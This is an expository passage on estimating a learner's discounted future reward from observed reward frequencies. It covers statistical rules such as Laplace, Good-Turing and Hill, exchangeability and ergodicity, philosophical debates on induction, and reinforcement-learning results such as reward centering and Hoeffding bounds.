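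The same problem is worse for the rare loss. Suppose the learner knows that a loss of 100 is possible and has gone 100 rounds without one. If it adds one count for a loss and one for no loss, it estimates the probability of a loss as 1/102, and its estimate of future reward at γ = 0.9 falls by 9.8. If it adds half a count for each, the estimate falls by 5. The correct reduction is 1, so ignoring the loss would have been more accurate than either rule. Adding 0.1 for each would have been almost exactly right, but the learner could not have worked that out from 100 rounds without a loss.

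An environment with the loss still produces a loss-free record 90% of the time, and that record looks the same as one from an environment without the loss. Any rule that uses only the record, however it counts past rewards, must then give both environments the same estimate. At γ = 0.99 their true values differ by 10, so the estimate is off by at least 5 in one of them. Only knowledge from outside the record, such as the loss rate in similar environments, can reduce this error.

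### When the possible outcomes are unknown

All of these rules need a list of possible rewards, and the estimate depends on the list's length. If the learner in the example allows for every whole number from 0 to 100, Laplace's rule adds 101 imaginary rewards with an average of 50, which raises the estimate from 15 to 477. Even after 909 rounds with an average reward of 1, the estimate would be 59. *Sparse Adaptive Dirichlet-Multinomial-like Processes* (2013) describes all the standard counts as problematic for large sets of outcomes.

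One response is to make the total weight depend on the data. Mourtada proposes adding D/d to the count of each of the d possible outcomes, where D is the number of different outcomes seen so far. The total weight is then D, however long the list of possible outcomes is. With three different rewards seen and 101 possible, the example's estimate is 194, well below 477 but still far above 10, because the average of the imaginary rewards is still 50. Methods of this type work very well for data compression, where only the probabilities matter. *Sparse Sequential Dirichlet Coding* (Veness and Hutter, 2012) describes one that performs nearly as well as a coder given in advance the set of symbols that will occur.

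If the learner has no list of possible rewards, it can reserve some probability for "something new" and divide the rest among the rewards it has seen. Sariev and Savov show why it should divide the rest in proportion to the observed frequencies. Suppose that the probability of a familiar reward depends only on its count and the number of rounds, and that the probability of a new one depends only on the number of rounds. After five rounds, the familiar rewards must then share the same total probability whether their counts are 4 and 1, 3 and 2, or all 1. Comparing such cases shows that a reward seen twice must have twice the probability of a reward seen once, a reward seen three times must have three times that probability, and so on.

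The size of the reserve still has to be estimated. A well-known estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited mainly to Alan Turing, is the number of outcomes seen exactly once divided by the number of observations, n. In the example only the reward of 1 has occurred once, so the estimated chance of a new reward is 1/5. *Finite sample properties of the mean occupancy counts and probabilities* (2016) gives the general version, in which the total probability of all outcomes seen r times is about (r+1)/n times the number of outcomes seen r+1 times. With only five observations this is badly wrong, because it gives a total probability of zero to the rewards 0 and 2, which have each occurred twice. The formula also fails to account for the rare loss if every ordinary reward has occurred many times, because no outcome has then been seen exactly once and the estimated chance of a new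 one is zero.

The estimate depends on the size of a new reward as well as its chance of occurring. If a new reward has a chance of 1/5 and could be anything from 0 to 4, the estimate at γ = 0.9 could be anything from 8 to 16.

### Forecasting between the observed values

When rewards lie on a continuous scale, the learner can use the distances between them. In 1968 the statistician Bruce Hill proposed a forecast for observations that are exchangeable and all different. The n past values divide the scale into n+1 gaps, and the next value falls into each gap with probability 1/(n+1), because exchangeability makes it equally likely to take any place in the ranking. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) illustrates the smallest cases. After one observation, the next is equally likely to be lower or higher, and after two, each of the three gaps has a probability of 1/3.

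The rewards 0.5, 1.2, 0.9, 2.1 and 0.3 again average 1. Hill's rule gives a probability of 1/6 to a reward above 2.1, where the empirical distribution gives zero. The rule does not determine where within a gap the value will fall, so *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data*, a paper from November 2026, uses lower and upper probabilities. Two of the six gaps lie entirely above 1 and a third lies partly above it, so the probability of a reward above 1 is between 2/6 and 3/6.

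Hill's outer gaps extend to infinity, so the expected reward has no limits unless the learner knows the range of possible rewards. If they lie between a and b, the smallest possible mean puts every value at the lower end of its gap, and the largest puts it at the upper end:

(tm + a)/(t+1) and (tm + b)/(t+1)

If rewards range from 0 to 4, the estimated expected reward lies between 0.83 and 1.5, and the value estimate at γ = 0.9 lies between 8.3 and 15. After 100 rewards, the limits on the value estimate would be only 0.4 apart.

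Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Posterior Inference via Hill's Prediction Model*, turn the rule into a complete forecast for a bounded range by making every position within a gap equally likely. They present it as an alternative to Pólya's urn, which can only repeat old values. In the example, the mean of this forecast is the average of the six gap midpoints, 7/6, and the estimate is 11.7. Prior counts can produce the same number, because the midpoints always average

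(tm + (a+b)/2)/(t+1)

which is the result of adding one imaginary reward in the middle of the range. For the value estimate, Hill's rule with evenly filled gaps is therefore the weighted form with θ = 1.

The resulting draws are not exactly exchangeable, but Bissiri and colleagues prove that they become so in the limit, which is enough for simulating a long-run average. The forecast within a gap can change slightly between the next round and the one after it, but its mean stays the same, so successive value estimates remain consistent.

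## When past frequencies are a reasonable guide to future rewards

All the rules in the previous section forecast from the rewards a learner has received and ignore their order. That makes sense if the order carries no information about future rewards. Otherwise, the estimate can be badly wrong even after a very long history.

### Exchangeable rewards

A learner regards its rewards as exchangeable if it gives the same probability to every ordering of the same rewards. For three rounds, for example,

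P(0, 0, 1) = P(0, 1, 0) = P(1, 0, 0)

and the same must hold for longer sequences. The counts are then all that matters for the forecast. The probability that a reward x follows a history h is

P(x | h) = P(h, x) / P(h)

and rearranging the rewards in h changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. Two histories with the same counts therefore lead to the same forecast.

Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that exchangeability describes the learner's information, not the mechanism behind the data. In their example, someone draws balls with replacement from an urn with an unknown share of white balls. The draws do not physically influence each other, but the observer learns something about the urn from each one, so the observer's probability for the next colour changes.

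Exchangeability does not determine how the counts should affect the forecast. Suppose an urn holds five balls marked 0 and five marked 1, and the learner draws all ten without replacement. Every order is equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. If the first three draws are 0s, the urn still contains two 0s and five 1s, so the next ball is a 1 with probability 5/7. The frequency rule gives a 1 probability zero. Each 0 drawn makes another 0 less likely, which is possible only because the supply is limited.

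### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti studied exchangeable sequences that can continue without end. He proved that a learner with such a sequence has the same probabilities as someone who believes that the rewards are independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution. If every reward is 0 or 1, the only unknown is the probability p of a 1. A sequence of n rewards with s 1s then has the probability

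P(r₁, …, rₙ) = ∫ pˢ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dπ(p)

The expression pˢ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˢ is the probability of the sequence for a known p. The integral averages it over all values of p, weighted by π, which represents how plausible the learner finds each value in advance. If all values are equally plausible, the formula gives the same probabilities as Laplace's rule. When more than two rewards are possible, a whole distribution F replaces p:

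P(r₁, …, rₙ) = ∫ F(r₁) × … × F(rₙ) dπ(F)

A learner who regards the rewards as exchangeable treats them as independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution. The frequencies of such draws converge to that distribution, so the learner is certain that the frequencies will converge, although it does not yet know to what. Fortini and Petrone also state that the learner's forecasts converge to the same limit. After a long history, forecasting from the frequencies alone therefore gives almost the same answer as using the learner's full set of beliefs.

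The learner can, however, be certain of something false. Suppose it is sure that a machine pays 1 with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, and initially finds both equally plausible. After three 1s in five rounds, the frequency is 0.6, but the learner considers the higher payout probability 80% likely and forecasts a 1 with probability 0.68. If the machine in fact pays 1 with probability 0.6, the frequency converges to 0.6, while the learner becomes increasingly sure of 0.8. At γ = 0.9, its value estimate approaches 8, whereas an estimate based on the frequency would approach the true value of 6.

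If the rewards are draws from one fixed distribution, a long record supports the claim that each of the next few rounds has an expected reward close to m, with no trend or cycle. The frequency estimate is then close to the true value. Individual rewards are no easier to predict, just as a long record of fair coin tosses does not help anyone predict the next toss.

### Stationary and ergodic rewards

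In many environments the order of rewards does matter, for example when good rounds tend to follow good rounds or when rewards come in cycles. Averages still converge under a weaker condition, which has two parts.

A process is stationary if the probability of a pattern does not depend on when the pattern starts. The pattern 0, 1, 0 must be as likely in rounds 501 to 503 as in rounds 1 to 3. Unlike exchangeability, stationarity allows 0, 1, 0 to be more likely than 0, 0, 1.

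A stationary process is ergodic if it does not split into separate regimes that the learner can never leave. A machine that is set at random, with equal probability, to pay either 1 forever or 0 forever is stationary but not ergodic. Its expected reward is 1/2 before it is set, but every learner will see an average of either 0 or 1. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, point out that ergodicity is not vital for prediction, because any stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones and the learner is, in effect, always in one of them.

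For a stationary and ergodic process, a theorem by George Birkhoff guarantees that the average reward so far, m, converges with probability 1 to the expected reward of a single round, λ. The shares of the different rewards converge too.

None of this guarantees a good estimate for the next few rounds. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1 and differs from the previous one with probability q. The long-run average is 1/2. After a 1, the expected reward k rounds later is 1/2 + ρᵏ/2, where ρ = 1−2q, and the true value is

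1/(2(1−γ)) + ρ/(2(1−γρ))

After a 0, we subtract the second term. With q = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the true value is 9.15 after a 1 and 0.85 after a 0. The frequency estimate converges to 5, so it ends up wrong by 4.15 in every round, however much data the learner has.

The frequency rule also conflicts directly with the belief that rewards are stationary but not exchangeable. Daswani and Leike's formula gives every future round the same probabilities. Fortini and Petrone cite a theorem by Olav Kallenberg that a stationary process is exchangeable if, after every history, all later rounds have the same forecast. A learner that always forecasts this way and believes its rewards are stationary must therefore also treat them as exchangeable.

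### What a learner can get from the order

A learner that doesn't assume exchangeability can find earlier rounds where the last few rewards were the same as they are now, and average the rewards that came next. In the example with q = 0.01, it would find that about 99% of 1s were followed by another 1. Györfi and colleagues show that if there are finitely many possible rewards and the learner always matches the last N rewards, this average converges to the correct expected next reward given those N rewards.

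In the 1970s the information theorist Thomas Cover asked whether some rule could use the whole past to learn to forecast the next outcome of every stationary and ergodic process of 0s and 1s. David Bailey and Boris Ryabko showed that no rule can, however many past rewards it matches. For any forecasting rule, there is such a process on which, with probability at least 1/8, errors of 1/4 or more keep occurring forever.

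Györfi and colleagues give a short proof. A hidden counter starts at 0, goes to 1 and then to 2. From 2 onwards it either rises by one or drops back to 0, each with probability 1/2. The learner sees only a reward attached to each number. The numbers 0 and 1 have a reward of 0, and the even numbers from 2 upwards have a reward of 1. The designer of the process sets the reward for each odd number from 3 upwards according to the rule's likely forecast when the counter first reaches the even number just below. If that forecast is more likely than not to be under 1/4, the odd number gets a reward of 1, which makes the true expected reward 1/2. Otherwise it gets a reward of 0, and the true expected reward is 0. Either way, the forecast is likely to be off by at least 1/4 when the counter first reaches each even number from 2 upwards.

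The traps become extremely rare because the counter seldom reaches a high value, so weaker guarantees are possible, as Morvai and Weiss (2007) explain in *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series*. One of their rules matches the longest recent pattern that has already occurred often enough. For every stationary and ergodic process of 0s and 1s, the rule's average error over all rounds goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, and so does the probability of a large error in a given round. If rewards in the distant past have a sufficiently small influence, every error eventually becomes small.

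These guarantees can take a long time to become useful. In the version that Morvai and Weiss analyse, the rule matches at most one past reward until round 1,048,576, and at most two until round 1,073,741,824. Another method in their survey forecasts only in rounds it selects. Its errors go to zero for all these processes, but for any process with lasting randomness, the round numbers it selects eventually grow like a tower of exponents.

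### Checking the order with runs

A learner can test whether its record looks exchangeable. Consider three records that each contain five 0s and five 1s:

- 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1
- 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1
- 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 1

All three records have an average of 0.5 and an estimate of 5 at γ = 0.9. They differ in their number of runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same reward. The first has 2 runs, the second 10 and the third 6.

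If the rewards are exchangeable, all 252 orders of five 0s and five 1s are equally likely. Any two neighbouring rewards differ with probability 5/9. There are nine neighbouring pairs, so the expected number of changes is 5 and the expected number of runs is 6. The general formula for a zeros and b ones is 1 + 2ab/(a+b). Only 2 of the 252 orders have two runs, and only 2 have ten, so each has a probability of 0.8%. About two thirds of the orders have five, six or seven runs.

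This calculation requires no assumption about how likely a 1 is, because exchangeability makes all orders with the same counts equally likely. If rewards can take many values, the learner can label each reward as above or below the median and count runs of the labels.

A surprising number of runs is evidence against exchangeability, but it does not show what process produced the rewards. Two blocks could mean that the environment has changed permanently, that it cycles slowly, or that rewards tend to repeat. If the change is permanent, the five 0s are irrelevant to future rewards, but if the environment cycles, 0s will return.

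An unremarkable number of runs is weak evidence of exchangeability, especially in a short record. For example, a learner might reject exchangeability when ten rewards, five of each kind, form three runs or fewer. If the rewards are exchangeable, this happens in 4% of such records. If each reward instead repeats the last one with probability 0.7, the learner rejects exchangeability in only about 30% of them. The test misses some patterns however long the record is. The sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on has 10 runs in its first 20 rounds, close to the 11 given by the formula, although anyone who spots the pattern can predict every reward.

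The test also requires the learner to have given some probability to non-exchangeable processes from the start. A learner certain that the rewards are exchangeable considers two neat blocks exactly as likely as any other specific order with the same counts, so it learns nothing from the order and keeps forecasting from the counts.

### Can anything justify the rule?

Even a perfect test would cover only past rewards. David Hume thought that we project the past into the future out of custom, and argued that no reasoning can support doing so. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. To rely on past cases, we must assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure logic cannot establish this assumption, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience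 to the future already relies on it.

John Stuart Mill replied that we do have evidence about the future. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he argued that we have "abundant experience of what was future", since every past forecast concerned rounds that had not yet happened and many of those forecasts succeeded. But this track record helps only if past success is a guide to later success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, a later version of Henderson's article, describes a "counterinductivist" who expects the opposite of what has happened so far and can defend this method in the same way. The method has nearly always failed, so by its own logic it should now succeed. Defenders of Mill's approach, such as the philosopher David Papineau, concede that it would not convert a sceptic. They see it as a check that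 people who already trust induction hold consistent beliefs.

De Finetti's theorem does not escape the dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. Probability theory then shows what follows from this assumption, but gives no reason to accept it. Even a learner that assumes exchangeability need not respond to evidence. If it gives equal probability to every possible sequence of 0s and 1s, it treats rewards as exchangeable, but it will still forecast a 1 with probability 1/2 after a thousand 1s in a row. Many philosophers accept this result. They see probability theory as like logic, which keeps conclusions consistent with premises but leaves the choice of premises to the user.

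### Reichenbach and the limiting frequency

Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument and tried to show something weaker, that the frequency rule will succeed if success is possible. He took the aim of induction to be finding the limit towards which a frequency converges. If there is such a limit, then by definition the observed frequency eventually comes within any chosen distance of it and stays there. If there is no limit, no rule can find one. Reichenbach compared someone using the rule to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could.

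Other rules converge to the same limit as the observed frequency, but they can give completely different forecasts for the next round. For example, a learner could add 1/t to the observed frequency in round t, or any other correction that shrinks to zero. It could also forecast a reward of 1 for a million rounds, regardless of what happened, and then switch to the observed frequency.

Reichenbach was aware of the problem and replied that the plain frequency is the simplest of these rules to use and carries the smallest risk. He also argued that even if a clairvoyant could predict events directly, we would still need induction to judge from the clairvoyant's record whether to believe the predictions. But that only supports using induction to choose between forecasters, and the clairvoyant might still forecast rewards better than the frequency rule. Salmon, in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication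 of induction*, acknowledges that Reichenbach's arguments have not persuaded most other philosophers, although he considers the problem genuine and important.

### Carnap's family of rules

Rudolf Carnap organised many of the competing rules into a family he called the continuum of inductive methods. Its formula is the earlier one for equal prior counts, (c + α)/(t + αd). When α = 0 it is the frequency rule, and when α is infinite it gives each of the d possible outcomes a probability of 1/d, whatever the data.

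The table shows the value estimates at γ = 0.9 for records in which 80% of the rewards are 1s and the rest are 0s.

| Added count α | After 5 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 7.14 | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 5.60 | 7.94 | 8.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.01 | 6.00 | 7.99 |

Every finite α passes Reichenbach's test, so his argument gives no reason to prefer one row to another. The family does make clear that a learner has to choose how much evidence should outweigh its initial forecast. Followers of de Finetti see no need for a uniquely correct choice. They take α to express an opinion or background knowledge, and they expect people with different opinions to come to agree as data accumulate. In the table, though, the last row takes hundreds of thousands of rounds to catch up, and a learner has to act in the meantime.

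### Goodman and the classification of outcomes

Before a learner can count outcomes, it has to decide which ones to treat as the same. Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that this choice can change what we predict from the same observations. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain time, or blue and observed later. Every emerald observed before that time is therefore both green and grue. If we extend "green" to later emeralds, we expect them to be green, but if we extend "grue", we expect them to be blue.

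The same can be done with rewards. Suppose a learner has received a reward of 1 in each of its first 100 rounds. Call a reward "gold" if it is a 1 in the first 100 rounds or a 0 in any later round. The frequency of 1s so far is 100%, and so is the frequency of gold rewards. At γ = 0.9, the learner's estimate is 10 if it projects the frequency of 1s, but 0 if it projects the frequency of gold rewards.

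Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "gold" as artificial just because its definition mentions a round number, since which definitions need one depends on the terms we start with. Someone who had grown up with "gold" and its opposite would need a round number to define an ordinary 1. He concluded that we extend past patterns into the future using some terms and not others because those terms are entrenched in our language, though this explains our practice better than it justifies it.

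More ordinary classifications raise the same issue. A learner could count how often a reward differs from the one before, instead of counting 0s and 1s. It could then use that frequency as q in the earlier formula for rewards that tend to repeat or alternate. The table applies both methods to the three records of ten rewards, which all end in a 1.

| Record | Changes | Estimate from counting rewards | Estimate from counting changes |
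|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks | 1 of 9 | 5 | 6.30 |
| Alternating | 9 of 9 | 5 | 4.74 |
| Mixed | 5 of 9 | 5 | 4.95 |

Both columns project observed frequencies into the future. Someone who counts rewards treats them as exchangeable, and someone who counts changes does the same with changes. The frequency rule gives no basis for choosing between the two.

John Norton concludes that there is no universal rule of induction to justify. On his account, each inference relies on particular facts about its subject. For example, a learner could trust its average because it knows that the machine shuffles its payouts before every round. Critics reply that such facts need inductive support of their own, and so do the facts behind them. They also doubt that Norton can avoid general rules altogether. Someone using the frequency rule can at least learn from his proposal to look for knowledge about how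 the rewards arise.

### Limits and the near future

Laurence BonJour and Salmon both object that Reichenbach's argument concerns only the long run, whereas people use induction in the short run. The objection is especially serious for a learner that discounts future rewards. At γ = 0.9, the next 44 rounds carry 99% of the weight, but no finite stretch of rewards affects a limiting frequency. If the limit is 1/2, the next 44 rewards could still all be 0 or all be 1. If the rewards after that averaged 1/2, the true value would be 0.05 in the first case and 9.95 in the second.

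Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives a sequence in which this kind of error never goes away. It consists of blocks of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average converges to 1/2, so the frequency rule does everything Reichenbach required of it. But after 99 blocks, in round 4,950, the estimate at γ = 0.9 is 5.05, while the next hundred rewards are 0s, so the true value is almost zero. One block later, the estimate is 4.95 and the true value is almost 10.

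Gerhard Schurz has tried to extend Reichenbach's approach to the short run. His method, called meta-induction, combines the forecasts of all available rules and gives more weight to those that have done better so far. In the long run its success rate matches that of the best available rule, whatever the data, and in the short run it can fall behind only by a limited amount. Schurz argues that these results justify using the frequency rule and its relatives now, because they have done best so far. Critics respond that the results justify using the combination, and support the frequency rule only while that rule dominates the mix. *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023) defends Schurz, arguing that the forecasts of the combination and the frequency rule do not need to agree nearly as closely as Henderson assumed. Still, meta-induction will predict poorly in the long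 run if all the available rules do.

### Blocks that double in length

In another of Hutter's sequences, the average does not even have a limit. The sequence starts with one 1, followed by two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. Each block, once complete, makes up just over half of the record so far, which is enough to keep moving the average. The average therefore swings forever between exactly 1/3, at the end of every block of 0s, and close to 2/3, at the end of every block of 1s after the first.

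The rewards are fixed in advance, so the true value is the discounted sum of future rewards. The table compares this sum with the frequency estimate at γ = 0.9.

| Last round of the block | Block just finished | Average so far | Frequency estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | four 1s | 0.714 | 7.14 | 3.53 |
| 15 | eight 0s | 0.333 | 3.33 | 8.21 |
| 31 | sixteen 1s | 0.677 | 6.77 | 0.34 |
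| 63 | thirty-two 0s | 0.333 | 3.33 | 9.99 |
| 127 | sixty-four 1s | 0.669 | 6.69 | 0.00 |
| 255 | 128 0s | 0.333 | 3.33 | 10.00 |

The true value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1/(1−γ). The estimate peaks when the true value is lowest, because a long block of 1s raises the average and is followed by an even longer block of 0s. At these points the error is about 6.7, and a constant estimate of 5 would do better. Over a whole late block, the frequency estimate's average error is about 4.6, barely below the constant estimate's error of 5.

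Hutter proved that, for a fixed sequence of rewards and geometric discounting, if the true value converges, then the average also converges and the frequency estimate converges to the true value. In this example, neither the true value nor the average converges. The true value would converge, to the equivalent of an average of 1/2, only if the learner's horizon grew faster than its age, so that it covered more and more blocks.

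The runs check detects the problem early. After 15 rounds the record has four runs, when between seven and eight would be expected under exchangeability, and only 2.9% of the possible orders have so few. By round 1,023 there are 10 runs instead of about 456. The check does not show that the blocks double, however. If the learner concludes only that rewards tend to repeat, and bases its estimate on how often they have changed, it will be nearly right in the middle of a long block. But at the end of round 1,023, after 512 rewards of 0, it would estimate a value of 0.76, just before a block of 1,024 rewards of 1.

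## How far the estimate can be from the true value

Suppose the rewards do settle down to a long-run average λ under the learner's policy. The frequency estimate can still miss the true value for two reasons. The average so far, m, may differ from λ, and the learner's current situation may make the next few rounds better or worse than average. Adding and subtracting λ/(1−γ) separates the two:

V̂(h) − V(h) = (m−λ)/(1−γ) + [λ/(1−γ) − V(h)]

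The term (m−λ)/(1−γ) is the averaging error, and the term in square brackets is the state gap.

The three-state cycle from Naik and colleagues gives a reward of 3 on the step from A to B and nothing on the other two steps. A learner that starts in A and takes 100 steps receives 34 of these rewards, so its average is 1.02, and it ends up in B. At γ = 0.9 its estimate is 10.2, while the true value in B is 8.97, so the total error is 1.23. The exact long-run average of 1 would give an estimate of 10, so 0.2 of the error is averaging error and the other 1.03 is the state gap. At γ = 0.99 the averaging error grows to 2, but the state gap is still about 1.

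More data reduces the averaging error but doesn't reduce the state gap, because the frequency rule gives the same estimate in A, B and C.

### The reward averaging time

Dong and colleagues limit the state gap with a quantity they call the reward averaging time, τ. It is the smallest number for which

|expected average reward over the next T rounds − λ| ≤ τ/T

holds from every history and for every T. Multiplying both sides by T makes this easier to picture. Over T rounds the learner expects a total of λT, plus a head start or minus a shortfall that depends on where it begins. τ is the largest head start or shortfall that can occur.

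In the cycle, λ = 1, so a learner earning the average reward would have a total of 1, 2 and 3 after one, two and three steps. Starting from A, the learner has 3, 3 and 3, so it is ahead by 2, then ahead by 1, then level. Starting from B, it has 0, 0 and 3, so it is behind by 1, then behind by 2, then level. Starting from C, it is behind by 1, then ahead by 1, then level. These gaps repeat every three steps and the largest is 2, so τ = 2.

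Dong and colleagues state that for every policy, history and discount factor,

|V(h) − λ/(1−γ)| ≤ τ

The paper omits the proof, but a short one follows from replacing discounting with a chance 1−γ that the process stops after each round. The true value is then the expected total reward before the stop. If the process lasts T rounds, the learner expects a total reward within τ of λT. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1−γ), so averaging over stopping times shows that the true value is within τ of λ/(1−γ).

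This limit does not depend on γ. As the horizon grows, values grow too, so the state gap becomes a smaller share of them. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) uses the same relationship in reverse. Its algorithm searches for a policy with a high average reward by solving a discounted problem with γ close to 1.

With a short horizon, the limit may be too loose to help. In the earlier example, a machine pays 0 or 1 and switches between them with probability 0.01 per round. After a 1, the expected rewards exceed the long-run average of 1/2 by 0.49, 0.48, 0.47 and so on. These excesses add up to τ = 24.5.

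| Discount factor γ | λ/(1−γ) | True value after a 1 | Difference | Difference as a share of the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 9.15 | 4.15 | 42% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 66.4 | 16.4 | 16% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 523.4 | 23.4 | 2.3% |

At γ = 0.9, all values lie between 0 and 10, so a limit of 24.5 on the state gap does not rule out any possible gap. At γ = 0.999, the limit is nearly exact and guarantees a state gap under 2.5% of the effective horizon.

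Some environments have no finite averaging time τ. In Hutter's sequence of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average converges to 1/2, but each block of 0s leaves the learner's total reward further below what 1/2 per step would have given than the previous block of 0s did. Dong and colleagues expect the best policies in complex environments to have extremely long or infinite averaging times, so they compare their learner with policies that have shorter ones.

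### The Laurent decomposition

The mathematician David Blackwell worked out in 1962 what the state gap consists of. For a Markov decision process with finitely many states and one long-run average, Naik and colleagues write his result as

V(s) = λ/(1−γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s)

where s is the current state. The differential value ṽ(s) is the total amount by which the rewards after s are expected to exceed λ per round, without discounting. The last term, e(s), corrects for the discounting and goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Mathematicians call a series of this kind, which includes a negative power such as 1/(1−γ), a Laurent series.

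Starting from A, the learner's lead keeps cycling through 2, 1 and 0, so A's differential value is the average of these, 1. The same calculation gives −1 for B and 0 for C. At γ = 0.9, the three terms add up as follows.

| State | λ/(1−γ) | ṽ | e | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.07 | 11.07 |
| B | 10 | −1 | −0.03 | 8.97 |
| C | 10 | 0 | −0.04 | 9.96 |

At γ = 0.99 the first column rises to 100, the differential values stay the same and e is below 0.01 in every state.

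The correction e is small here because the cycle repeats every three steps, well within the horizon. In the switching machine, e is about −20, because a 1 has a differential value of 24.5 but the state gap at γ = 0.9 is only 4.15 in size. Most of the extra reward that follows a 1 comes too late to count for much with an effective horizon of ten rounds.

Although λ/(1−γ) is usually the largest term, it may not help in choosing between actions. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) describes two loops, one with rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the other with rewards of 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Both average 1 per step, so after long experience of either loop, the frequency estimate at γ = 0.9 is about 10. The true values at the start are 10.53 for the first loop and 9.47 for the second, and this difference comes entirely from terms that the frequency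 estimate leaves out.

### Learning the average separately

Many learning algorithms store a separate value for each state and have to learn the large common term λ/(1−γ) again and again. Small errors in learning it can hide the differences between states. Naik and colleagues avoid this by subtracting an estimate of the average from every reward and learning only the remainder. They call the method reward centering. If r̄ is the current estimate of the average, the temporal difference error on a move from state s to state s′ becomes

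(r − r̄) + γV(s′) − V(s)

In the row of seven states, where the long-run average is 0.25, an ordinary learner with all its values set to zero starts off wrong by about 2.5 at γ = 0.9 and 25 at γ = 0.99. Centering reduced the error much faster but left a slightly higher final error, because the estimate of the average kept changing.

Another test used a queue of jobs with four priorities. The learner accepted or rejected each job, depending on how many servers were free, and earned more for accepting higher-priority jobs. The table shows the typical size of the values it learned by the end of training.

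| Discount factor γ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.5 |

The learner earned less when γ was close to 1, but only without centering. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward considerably changed the performance of the learner without centering, but hardly affected the learner with centering.

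A learner that keeps the two parts separate can also change its discount factor with little computation. In state A of the cycle, the remainder at γ = 0.9 is 1.07. Adding this to the common term for γ = 0.99, which is 100, gives an estimate of 101.07, close to the true value of 101.01.

The method suits tasks that continue indefinitely. In a maze where every step until the exit gives a reward of −1, centering turns every reward into 0, so the learner has no basis for choosing a short route over a long one.

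*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested centering on larger problems, using several common algorithms to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Without centering, adding 100 to every reward ruined almost all of the robot controllers, even though it does not change which behaviour is best. Centering removed this harm completely, and it improved or maintained performance in all the tasks with their original rewards.

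The improvement varied widely. One algorithm, SAC, gained 158% on average across 15 robot tasks, but nearly all of this came from a swimming robot, where it gained 2,273%. Its average gain on the other 14 tasks was about 7%. Wan and colleagues also found that discount factors very close to 1 still reduced long-term performance, though much less than without centering. In the smaller tests by Naik and colleagues, such discount factors had affected only the speed of learning.

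In most of these experiments, the learner updated r̄ with the temporal difference error instead of the plain difference r − r̄. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) shows that this can go wrong when a neural network stores the values. An update to a table changes a value by exactly the step size times the error, but the same update to a network may change the prediction by a different amount. The estimated average diverged when a learner using a related method that does not discount played the Atari game Breakout.

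Rojas and Lee instead update the average with the actual change in the network's predictions, divided by the step size. This made the estimate more stable in Breakout. In Pong, where they tested reward centering, both versions were stable and theirs scored higher. A plain average of past rewards cannot diverge in this way, because it always stays between the lowest and highest reward so far.

### How many rewards the average needs

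The averaging error depends on how close m is to λ. For independent rewards between 0 and 1 with the same mean λ, the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a bound in 1963 that requires no other knowledge of their distribution. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it for sums of rewards. For the average of t rewards, it becomes

P(|m−λ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2tε²)

The proof uses the expected value of exp(θ(r−λ)) for any positive θ. This expectation grows quickly with θ if large deviations are likely, but for a reward between 0 and 1 it is at most exp(θ²/8). Because the rewards are independent, their expectations multiply, which gives at most exp(tθ²/8) for t rewards. If the average exceeds λ by ε or more, the product of the exponentials is at least exp(θtε), so the probability of this is at most exp(tθ²/8 − θtε). This bound is smallest at θ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2tε²). The same bound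 holds for deviations below λ, so the probability of a deviation of at least ε in either direction is at most 2exp(−2tε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40/(2t)). For 100 rewards, this is 0.136, so the average is within 0.136 of λ in at least 95% of such records. In those records, the averaging error is at most 1.36 when γ = 0.9 and 13.6 when γ = 0.99.

To keep the averaging error within E at the same confidence, the learner needs

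t = ln 40 / (2E²(1−γ)²)

rewards, a number that grows with the square of the effective horizon.

| Discount factor γ | Rewards needed for an error of at most 1 | Rewards needed for an error of at most 10% of the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 185 | 185 |
| 0.99 | about 18,400 | 185 |
| 0.999 | about 1.84 million | 185 |

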